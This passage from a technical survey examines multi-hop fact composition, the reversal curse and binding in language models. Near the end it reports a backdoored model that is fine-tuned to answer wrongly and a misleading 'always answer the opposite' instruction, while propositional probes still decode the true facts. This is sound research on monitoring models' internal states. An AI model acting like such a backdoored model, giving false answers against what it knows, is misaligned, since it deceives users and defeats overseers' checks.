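The results only partly support Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis. In the standard model, the bridge state at layer 5 had almost no similarity (cosine −0.003) to the state the model forms when it reads the entity's name. But the same mismatch exists in questions about combined facts, which the model answers correctly. Upper layers can evidently learn to read a bridge entity in its output form, but they do not store the isolated facts in a way that lets this form retrieve them.

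### Teaching the model that the two forms are the same

Training examples can also link the two forms explicitly. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on single facts, with no two-hop questions. They then added examples with a bridge entity as the input and the same entity as the correct output. With one type of first-hop relation, several kinds of transformer answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly after this training.

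But the models seem to have reached these answers by a shortcut. The method worked even in a one-layer network that just adds up the contributions of its input tokens. For a subject $a$ and relations $r_1$ and $r_2$, the score of a possible answer $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = W_{a,y} + W_{r_1,y} + W_{r_2,y}$$

The relations determine the type of entity the network outputs, so the correct answer $c$ can win only if $W_{a,c}$ is high. Training never pairs the subject $a$ with $c$, but the added examples make both $W_{b,b}$ and $W_{b,c}$ high for the bridge entity $b$. Gradient descent tends towards solutions that share structure, so learning to produce $b$ from $a$ also raises $W_{a,c}$. The network then maps the subject directly to the answer. Accuracy fell in every architecture as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine.

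*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a similar simplified setting. Large language models can already repeat a name, and Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives them this link in latent form. If so, the lack of this link can't explain why Llama failed with Russ and Hay.

Evidence from larger models points more clearly to the form of the bridge entity. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on changed facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. When asked for the head of state of that person's country, the models were right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the same chains with the original facts.

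Shi then recorded the model's hidden state for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the phrase describing the person's country. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from at most 28 percent to about 54 percent. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave an accuracy of at most 20 percent. The second lookup therefore still largely worked, but fine-tuning had not supplied the input it needed.

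This diagnosis suggests a training method. Shi added a loss that pulls the state $h$ at the descriptive phrase towards the state $e$ that the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

A second loss term keeps the corresponding states for other people unchanged. With both terms, accuracy reached 62 to 71 percent, higher than the models' accuracy on their original facts. The two extra losses from Balesni and colleagues' Experiment 2 did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. One targets the word the model should produce and the other targets that word's initial embedding, whereas Shi's loss targets the state after the model has processed the name.

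### Running the same layers twice

When facts are stored in the lower layers but not the upper ones, a looped transformer can retrieve them on its second pass through the same layers. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the first four and last four layers let their model combine isolated facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than it learned to combine other facts.

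Zhang and colleagues tested the same design on random symbols and on statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The columns show the types of the first and second facts.

| Looped model and data | Combined, combined | Isolated, combined | Combined, isolated | Isolated, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
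| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The improvement over zero is large, but its exact size is uncertain. In an appendix, the looped GPT-style model scores about 60 percent on symbols when both facts are isolated, and deeper looped models score higher, so the 84 percent may come from a deeper version.

Looping also makes the two forms of the bridge entity more similar. Because the same weights have to process both, the cosine similarity between them rose from −0.003 to 0.81. It is therefore hard to tell whether the improvement comes from the shared facts or from the matching form. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that both matter. They kept separate weights but trained the upper half on all the single facts, presented as embeddings. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when a combined fact came first and an isolated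 one second, but fell from over 80 percent to about 6 percent when the order was reversed. When both facts were isolated, it was only about 4 percent.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that a four-layer model trained on a dataset of the same size learned to combine isolated facts when it reused its layers. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a simple looped model combines facts in its second pass but is still far from perfect outside its training distribution.

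### Facts that never served as a second step

The accounts so far imply that a model can use a fact as a second step only after seeing it used that way. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with training questions that never used selected facts as second steps, though some of those facts still appeared as first steps. The model failed on new questions that needed the selected facts as second steps, but its performance on other questions was unaffected. Facts that appeared more often as second steps also became usable earlier.

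A model trained only on two-hop questions, and never on the individual facts, still learned to answer new two-hop questions about the same facts, although it took longer.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model may be unable to use a bridge entity even when it can be read from the model's hidden states. Early in training, the logit lens identified the bridge entity in 92 percent of cases involving combined facts, but the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. Patching those states into other questions almost never produced the answer they implied. The model succeeded later, when its states for the same entity became similar across questions.

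Karmim and colleagues found the same dependence on exposure in ordinary sentences. Two-hop accuracy reached 76 percent in GPT-2 and 78 percent in a Llama-style model of the same size for invented people who had appeared in composed statements, but stayed at chance for those who had not. None of the nine formats they tried, including plain sentences and structured triples, helped with people missing from composed statements.

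Accuracy depended on whether the statements named the bridge entity. A statement that leaves it out might give the birthday of "Zinedine's closest friend" without naming the friend. GPT-2 trained only on statements of this kind reached 54 percent accuracy with sentences and 71 percent with triples, compared with 2 percent when trained only on statements that named the bridge entity. Even the best-trained models remained at chance on three-hop questions about people they had seen in composed statements.

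### The cost of longer chains

Models can learn longer chains, but they need many more examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* describes small GPT-2 models that learned facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The researchers increased the number of training questions until accuracy on new questions exceeded 80 percent.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
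|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten, which is why the researchers call the growth exponential. This pattern rests on three data points, and they tested two-hop questions with only one amount of data, so two hops may need less than the table shows. A pretrained GPT-2 also needed ten times as many questions for three hops as for two, and a hundred times as many for four.

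The main cause is the number of possible combinations of relations, which is $20^k$ for $k$ hops. With only one relation allowed at each of the first two steps, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Introducing shorter chains first also reduced the data needed for four-hop questions, from 100 times the base amount to five times.

The results from these models don't contradict Ye and colleagues' finding about exposure. The two-hop training set has about 2,000 possible second facts and 20,000 questions, so each of these facts is used as the second step about ten times on average. The test questions are new pairings of facts that the model has already practised combining with other facts.

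Longer chains also need more layers. On a smaller version of the task, accuracy first exceeded 90 percent with three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$, assuming that attention patterns don't depend on which person the question names:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the numerical precision in bits, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. For a model the size of GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound shows that the required depth eventually grows with $k$, but it places no practical limit on chains of a few hops.

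### From small models to large ones

The small-model results may explain why Balesni and colleagues saw complete failure with Russ and partial success with Nadia. In the experiment with Russ, the training data never used the test facts as second steps, and small models score near zero under that condition. Nadia's favourite language was also an isolated fact, but the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, came from pretraining. If pretraining text used that fact as a second step, for instance by mentioning "the creator of the language", the question is of a kind that small models can answer. Confirming this would require searching the pretraining data.

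The same reasoning could explain why large models often combine natural facts. Ordinary text refers to well-known people and places through descriptions, so a familiar fact has many chances to serve as a second step, even if the pair in a question has never occurred. Smaller models can also combine natural facts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters knew nearly all the single facts in 20 natural two-hop chains, and each completed 11 or 12 of them. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

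However, the data that small models need looks unlike natural text. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for grokking at about 5.4 two-hop questions per fact and cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a well-known collection of real two-hop questions. That collection is not a pretraining corpus, so the ratio in large models' pretraining data is unknown. Large models may also store the same fact in more than one layer, which would give them the second copy that small models must be trained to build. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance on large models.

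Size alone did not remove the failure, since even GPT-4o could not combine the facts about Russ and Hay. But the models trained from scratch were far smaller, with at most 774 million parameters in Karmim and colleagues' tests, so their results don't show how the models that answered more than half of Greenblatt's two-hop questions would handle isolated facts.

It is also unclear how often large models answer two-hop questions in two steps. Lin and colleagues found that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned large models coincided with a direct association between subject and answer, as in their one-layer network. Shi's interventions show that the bridge entity can still matter. In models trained with the new loss, putting the old entity back at the bridge reduced accuracy from just over 50 percent to between 12 and 31 percent, whereas a model that relied only on a direct association would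 have been unaffected. But Shi used only bridge entities the models had already learned, such as Japan. For someone like Hay, who appears only in the fine-tuning data, the model may have no well-formed state to copy.

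## The reversal curse: learning "A is B" without learning "B is A"

The reversal curse involves only one fact, whereas a two-hop question can fail because the model does not carry the result of one lookup into the next. A model that has learned "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can name Tom Cruise's mother but may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

### The first experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented people. They had GPT-4 write facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another 30 put the description first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that models could learn that such facts are reversible. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it appeared in, fine-tuned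 GPT-3 and Llama 1 models on the result, and asked questions in both directions. The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

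A model could score zero and still have learned something about the reverse direction. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave 12 fine-tuned GPT-3 models the descriptions from the name-first set and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any model, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was slightly less likely on average. Enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents did not help either.

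Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent of popular celebrities 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training data is unknown, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models, which were not trained to withhold such information, showed the same pattern. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts mention the parent before the celebrity.

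### Neither forgetting nor faulty logic

Forgetting can't explain these results, because the same model still answers the question in the original direction. Faulty logic can't explain them either, because models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the invented facts in the prompt and asked for them in reverse, GPT-3 models of all four sizes scored 100 percent, except for one score of 97 percent by the smallest. The models can do this because attention can go back to where a fact appears in the prompt, which it can't do for a fact stored in the weights.

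Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether reversal failures come from the logic of a relation or from the order of the names. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families, with some facts appearing in only one form, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the question still gives A and asks for B. Under favourable training conditions, the models answered more than 95 percent of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave B and asked for A. The models had learned the inverse relation, so the order of the names caused the failure. A diffusion language model, which does not generate text from left to right, did not have this difficulty.

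*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives a general definition that reflects this distinction. A model has the curse if it handles statements of the form $aRb$ but has trouble with $bR^{-1}a$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. A model that inferred "Mary is Tom's son" from "Tom is Mary's son" would instead be making a logical error.

### Newer models

Newer models still have trouble with reverse questions about ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but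 without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when the questions were multiple-choice. Reasoning before answering helped especially with reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store these facts but can't always recall them. However, the multiple-choice result doesn't show that the stored link works in both directions. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk, following the link in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidate bands and check each one.

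Many facts from Wikipedia also appear in other texts in the opposite order, so these scores are weak evidence of how a model handles facts it has seen in only one order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this case by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, on new facts. With standard training, its accuracy on reverse questions was close to zero.

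### Weights that change in one direction

One explanation is that training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B and leaves the link from B to A unchanged. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved this for two simplified models. The simpler one predicts the next token $y$ from a single token $x$. In the easiest case, the score of $y$ is a single weight, $\Theta_{x,y}$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One training step on the pair $(x, y)$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

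$$\Delta\Theta_{x,y} = \eta\,\bigl(1 - p(y \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \Delta\Theta_{x,k} = -\eta\,p(k \mid x) \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

All the weights that change are links from $x$. Suppose the vocabulary is Tom, Mary, Bob and Ann, all weights start at zero, and $\eta = 1$. After one step on "Tom, Mary", the weights are:

| Input | Tom | Mary | Bob | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
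| Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Mary given Tom has risen from 25 to 48 percent, while the probability of Tom given Mary is still 25 percent.

The researchers proved that in a one-layer transformer, the probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse never exceeds $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. This holds even if the model has learned other pairs in both directions. They found the same pattern in a 24-layer transformer trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. For those 60, its predictions in the unseen direction were no better than guessing, and the corresponding weights stayed near zero.

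A comment on the LessWrong post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* describes how a large model might implement such a one-way link. A feed-forward neuron would respond to "Tom" followed by "Cruise" and raise the score of "Mary". It would not help the model answer the reverse question, because it does not respond to "Pfeiffer".

The proof for the transformer treats the links between tokens as separate weights, so nothing connects a name as an input with the same name as an output. It shows how the curse arises when that connection is missing, but it doesn't show that every transformer must lack it.

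### One order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to what training asks the model to predict. The probability of two tokens occurring together can be written in two equivalent ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Left-to-right training on "A is B" teaches a model only to predict B from A. The model can learn this perfectly and still be poor at predicting A from B, although the two predictions should agree. A sequence of $D$ tokens can be predicted in $D!$ different orders, so reversal is only one case of a wider problem. For example, a model trained on a list of footballers, each followed by position and nationality, may describe any player correctly but invent names when asked who plays in a given position.

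If the order of prediction is the cause, training on other orders should help. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with pairs of two-token keys and values. One method added a copy of the text with all tokens reversed. Two others hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in using the text on both sides.

| Training method | Key to value | Value to key |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
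| Left to right, plus reversed tokens | 100% | 0% |
| Hide a fixed share of tokens | 21% | 22% |
| Hide a random share of tokens | 100% | 100% |

Reversing every token fails because it also reverses the words within each name. The model learns to produce "Cruise Tom" after "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but the question and answer use the normal name order. Reversing the order of the entities while leaving each one intact solved the task. Hiding a fixed share of tokens often leaves part of a name visible, so the model rarely has to produce a whole name from the other entity alone. When the share is random, the model is trained on every combination of hidden and visible tokens.

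Hiding a random share of tokens helped less on realistic data. On invented biographies, it raised accuracy from 0 to 68 percent when the model had to give a person's name from their birth date. On Wikipedia text, it raised reverse accuracy in small models only from 4.3 to 7.9 percent and lowered forward accuracy from 14 to 11 percent.

The explanations from weights and from prediction order are closely related. The objective determines which predictions the model is trained to make, and the weight updates explain why the others don't improve. Both explanations imply that the model must be trained to predict the entity that normally comes first. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this with two methods that hide tokens. On three datasets, the methods reached between 17 and 100 percent accuracy on reverse questions. When the researchers never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to zero on all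 three.

### A failure to bind one concept to itself

The third explanation starts from a result that seems to contradict the first two. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Boshi Wang and Huan Sun found that an ordinary transformer can learn to reverse facts if each person and relation is represented by a single learnable vector instead of words. They trained the models on many facts in both directions, using six pairs of inverse relations. For a separate group of people, the models saw each fact in only one direction and were tested on the other.

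The models were scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so a perfect model scores 1. Standard left-to-right models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 without reversed copies of the test facts.

The 24-layer model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues also had one token per entity but failed completely. It saw 140 pairs in both directions, whereas the smallest test here included two-way facts about 2,500 people and ran for up to three million training steps. The papers don't establish which difference matters. Still, the positive result shows that left-to-right prediction doesn't make reversal impossible.

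Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten people. Standard language models then scored 0.0 percent on reversal, regardless of their depth and whether they used the same vectors for input and output. Wang and Sun propose two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

**Inconsistency** means that the model represents the same person differently as a subject and as an object. When the model reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers combine the two tokens into a representation of her. When it predicts "Mary Stone" as someone's wife, its upper layers form a representation of her. If the model doesn't treat the two as the same person, learning "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" links Tom as a subject to Mary as an object. The question "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" starts from Mary as a subject, a representation that training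 never linked to the fact.

**Entanglement** means that learning about one person also changes the representation of another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two people, built from the neuron activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that their names produce. If one training step has loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, the first vector changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

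The first term is the update intended for $a$, and the second is interference from $b$. If both sets of activations have length 1 and their overlap $\alpha^\top\beta$ is 0.3, 30 percent of the update intended for $b$ also reaches $a$. Updates for two people called Mary could interfere in this way even if the people have nothing else in common. The formula covers one layer and omits the residual connection, but the distortion can build up over several layers.

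### A design that overcomes the curse

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun adapted the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design proposed by Yann LeCun that predicts representations instead of raw data. They divided the transformer into a lower part, the recognition module, which turns each name into a vector, and an upper part, which takes the vectors for Tom and "wife" and predicts the vector the recognition module produces for Mary. Training pushes the predicted vector closer to Mary's than to those of other people and relations in the same batch, so the model's representation of Mary as a predicted object has to match its representation of her as a subject in the input.

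This model learned to reverse facts, but it did worse as it got deeper and as more people shared each first or last name. When 20 people shared each name token, the deeper versions scored close to zero. Both patterns fit the entanglement account.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce the overlap. Widening the hidden states from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little, while replacing the last feed-forward layer of the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has a very large number of slots and activates only a few for each input, so each name can have its own slot and $\alpha^\top\beta$ can be close to zero. Capacity doesn't explain the improvement, because the wider recognition module had almost as many effective parameters (61.1 million, against 61.4 million for the memory layer).

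A standard language model with the memory layer still failed. In these experiments, separating the representations of different people helped only once the model represented each person consistently.

The design depends heavily on what the experimenters already knew, because they told the model where each name ends and which layer should hold the concept. The memory layer works because every name belongs to exactly one person. In real text, Mary may also appear as "Tom's wife" or "Mrs Smith", and separate slots for those phrases would prevent the model from connecting them. Wang and Sun acknowledge both limits and consider the underlying problem far from solved. Their results show that inconsistency can cause the curse in small models, but they did not measure how inconsistent representations are in large language models.

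### What the remedies reveal about the causes

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also trains models on a reversed copy of each string, keeping selected parts, such as names, intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The first two explanations predict this improvement, since the model practises the missing direction.

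Training on reversed text can also teach models false facts. In one test by Kitouni and colleagues, reversing the entities without marking the text as reversed made models confuse relations such as parent and child in 44 percent of cases. Marking the reversed text reduced these errors to zero.

If inconsistency is the cause, such training stores the fact a second time without removing the inconsistency. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence for this in models trained with hidden tokens. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A probe also couldn't reliably tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to certain other facts, so the models had no recognisable direction for reversing a fact. The distance measurements used only 20 facts, and the probe could have missed a nonlinear connection. Still, the models seem to store a fact and its reverse separately, so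 correcting one might leave the other unchanged.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a remedy to reversal that Lin and colleagues used for two-hop questions. The remedy, which comes closer to the binding explanation, is to add examples such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which connect Bob as an input with Bob as an output.

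In a one-layer transformer, such examples change which solution training prefers. Gradient descent there favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which measures how complex a matrix is. A simplified case with only Alice and Bob shows the effect. Let the rows be inputs and the columns outputs, and let $x$ be the untrained link from Bob to Alice. Without and with the identity examples, the norms are

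$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* = 1 + |x|, \qquad \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* = \sqrt{(x-1)^2 + 4} \quad (x \le 1)$$

The first is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns no reverse link. The second is smallest at $x = 1$, so the reverse link appears without any training on it.

The method worked less well in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented marriages. Reverse accuracy was zero with the facts alone and about 50 percent with the added examples. The plain example "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." This wording also teaches a shortcut in which the model copies the name it has just read and answers that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the names were single-token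 numbers, but 10 percent for three-token names.

Even partial success matters, because no training example required the model to get from Bob to Alice. Training in the exact reverse direction is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The result also suggests that the link between a name's two roles matters, as Wang and Sun propose, but because success depends on the wording, it is hard to say what the model learned.

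### Two meanings of "binding"

In a prompt about Alice and Bob, binding links two different things, a person and a country, and the model does this temporarily in its hidden states with tags such as binding IDs. In Wang and Sun's account, binding joins two representations of the same thing, Mary as a subject and Mary as an object, and the model has to learn the connection in its weights. They call this conceptual binding and cite Feng and Steinhardt's work as part of the evidence that transformers are good at another kind, perceptual binding.

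In both misbinding and the reversal curse, the model needs something that connects two representations, and overlap between tags or between names causes interference. But misbinding produces a predictable wrong answer, such as giving Alice's country for Bob, while after a failed reversal the correct name is no more likely than a random one. A failed reversal has no comparable competing attribute in the prompt, so a method that detects misbinding by looking for one would not detect it.

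The reversal curse has more in common with two-hop failure than with binding errors. In two-hop failure, the model retrieves the bridge entity in the form it uses for outputs but may need it in the form it uses for inputs. In reversal, the model has the input form of the entity but needs the output form.

| | Two-hop failure | Reversal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned | Russ → Hay, Hay → Showing | Tom → Mary |
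| Question | Russ → ? → Showing | Mary → Tom |
| Form of the shared entity the model has | Hay as output | Mary as input |
| Form its stored fact is linked to | Hay as input | Mary as output |
| Does writing the name help? | Yes | No, the question already contains it |

Chain of thought repairs two-hop failures because the model has stored both facts in the direction it needs and fails only to pass the result of the first lookup to the second. In the reversal case, no stored link starts from Mary, so chain of thought helps only if the model can come up with Tom some other way and then check who his wife is. Reusing the same layers helps with two-hop questions but probably wouldn't supply the missing link, since a second pass would find the same one-way fact.

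The mismatch also seems to matter more for reversal than for multi-hop composition. In Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, the two forms of the bridge entity differed, but the upper layers could learn to read the output form. In Wang and Sun's models with two-token names, reversal failed completely until the two forms matched.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues derive the reversal curse and the failure to chain facts from the same property of their simplified transformer. Training on A→B and B→C strengthens neither B→A nor A→C. A consistent representation of each concept might therefore help with both, and Wang and Sun tested a task that combines them. Their model learned thousands of facts such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", and had to find a value three steps away from the known ones. After adding 5 and 3, it has to reverse "X plus Y equals Z" to conclude "Z equals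 8". With JEPA and memory layers, the model did better than the 2025 general-purpose models o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. Standard transformers trained on the facts failed. However, the successful model worked out intermediate values while it was learning the facts, so the test doesn't show that it could combine two already learned facts for the first time when answering a question.

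## Is the correct binding still present when the answer is wrong?

After a failed reversal, the model's weights contain no usable link from Mary to Tom. A binding error is different because the fact is in the prompt. A model that says Bob lives in Paris may have linked him to Thailand correctly and then failed to use the link. Researchers can look for it at three moments before the model answers:

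- While the model reads the context, the hidden states at "Bob" and "Thailand" may show that the two belong together. These states can't depend on the question, which comes later.
- Once the model has read the question, the state at the last token may contain the attribute it has looked up for Bob.
- In the last layers, that same state is about to become the scores for possible answers.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) report in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* that a 40-layer model retrieves the tag at "Bob" around layer 15 and uses the tag to find the country around layer 30. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar window in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where blocking attention from the last token to the queried word in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 percent.

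### Decoding facts from the context

Propositional probes turn a model's hidden states for a text into a list of facts, such as "Alice lives in Laos". Feng and colleagues built them for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so a correct list has six facts. The researchers fixed the possible words in advance at 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.

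The method begins by finding the words. For each country $v$, the researchers averaged the layer-20 states at that country's token and subtracted the average for all countries, which gave a vector $w_v$. The country probe then classifies a state $h$ as

$$P(h) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_v \, w_v^\top h & \text{if } \max_v w_v^\top h > \theta \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\theta$ keeps the probe from assigning a country to every token. Names, occupations and foods have probes of the same kind.

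The method then pairs each attribute with a name, using a measure of how similar their tags are:

$$d(s, t) = s^\top U S^2 U^\top t = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \sigma_j^2 \,(u_j^\top s)(u_j^\top t)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the layer-15 states of a name and an attribute. The columns $u_j$ of $U$ are 50 directions that span the binding subspace, and $\sigma_j$, on the diagonal of $S$, is the weight of each direction. Each attribute goes to the name with the highest $d$. Suppose there were only one direction, with weight 1, and the states had values along it of 2 for Alice, −2 for Bob and 1.5 for Laos. Then $d$ would be 3 for Alice with Laos and −3 for Bob with Laos, so Laos would go to Alice.

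To find these directions, Feng and colleagues first erased the tags in a prompt about two people by moving both names' tags to their midpoint, and likewise both countries' tags. The model could then only guess, with an average probability of 0.5 for the right country. Next they considered adding a vector $x$ to the first name's state and $y$ to the first country's state, and subtracting the same vectors from the second pair. If $F(x, y)$ is the resulting probability of the right answer, it should rise only when $x$ and $y$ act as matching tags:

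$$F(x, y) \approx 0.5 + x^\top H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F, \qquad H = U S V^\top$$

The singular value decomposition of the second derivative $H$ ranks the pairs of directions that restore the binding. The researchers kept the top 50 of 5,120 pairs. When they swapped the parts of two names' states that lie in the resulting subspace, the model swapped the two people's attributes. This also worked with three people, although $H$ came from prompts about two.

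### Stories, Spanish and misleading instructions

Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the probed model for each fact. They scored the probes' list of facts and the model's list by how often all six facts were right, and by overlap, which is the number of facts shared with the true list divided by the number of distinct facts in either list. If one of the six attributes is assigned to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

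| Text | Model's answers: all right | Overlap | Probes: all right | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading instruction | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
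| Spanish stories, model with backdoor | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

On Spanish stories, part of the loss came from failing to identify the words, since the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58 percent of texts. The binding subspace was essential, since replacing it with 50 random directions reduced overlap on the templates to 0.33. That is the score for assigning three of the six attributes correctly, which gives three shared facts out of nine distinct ones.

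Placing the misleading instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text sharply reduced the model's accuracy but left the decoded facts almost unchanged. For the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The model's answers were never right, but the probes' overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

These results show that a model can give a false answer while its hidden states still contain the true fact. But the researchers induced these errors, and a model has to know the true answer to reliably avoid giving it. The model answered every question on the plain templates correctly, so there were no ordinary misbindings to examine.

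A third test comes closer to an ordinary error. The texts gave the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations, and researchers used probes to link each occupation to a gender. Both the probes and the model's answers were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, though the probes were much less biased. So the stereotype seems to affect the binding as the model reads the text, and then the answer further.

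The probes also have trouble with some simple texts. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. In one test, the text introduced Alice and Bob, then gave Bob's country before Alice's, referring to the two people as "the latter" and "the former". The probes got both countries right 44 percent of the time. Random pairing would give 25 percent, and pairing by order of mention would give zero. The subspace therefore seems to encode a mixture of order and binding. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76 percent.

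Even a perfect probe of the context would miss errors that arise later. If the model processes a passage about Alice and Bob and then retrieves the wrong country, its hidden states at their names are the same as if it had answered correctly. When the binding in those states is correct but the answer is wrong, we can conclude only that the error occurred later.

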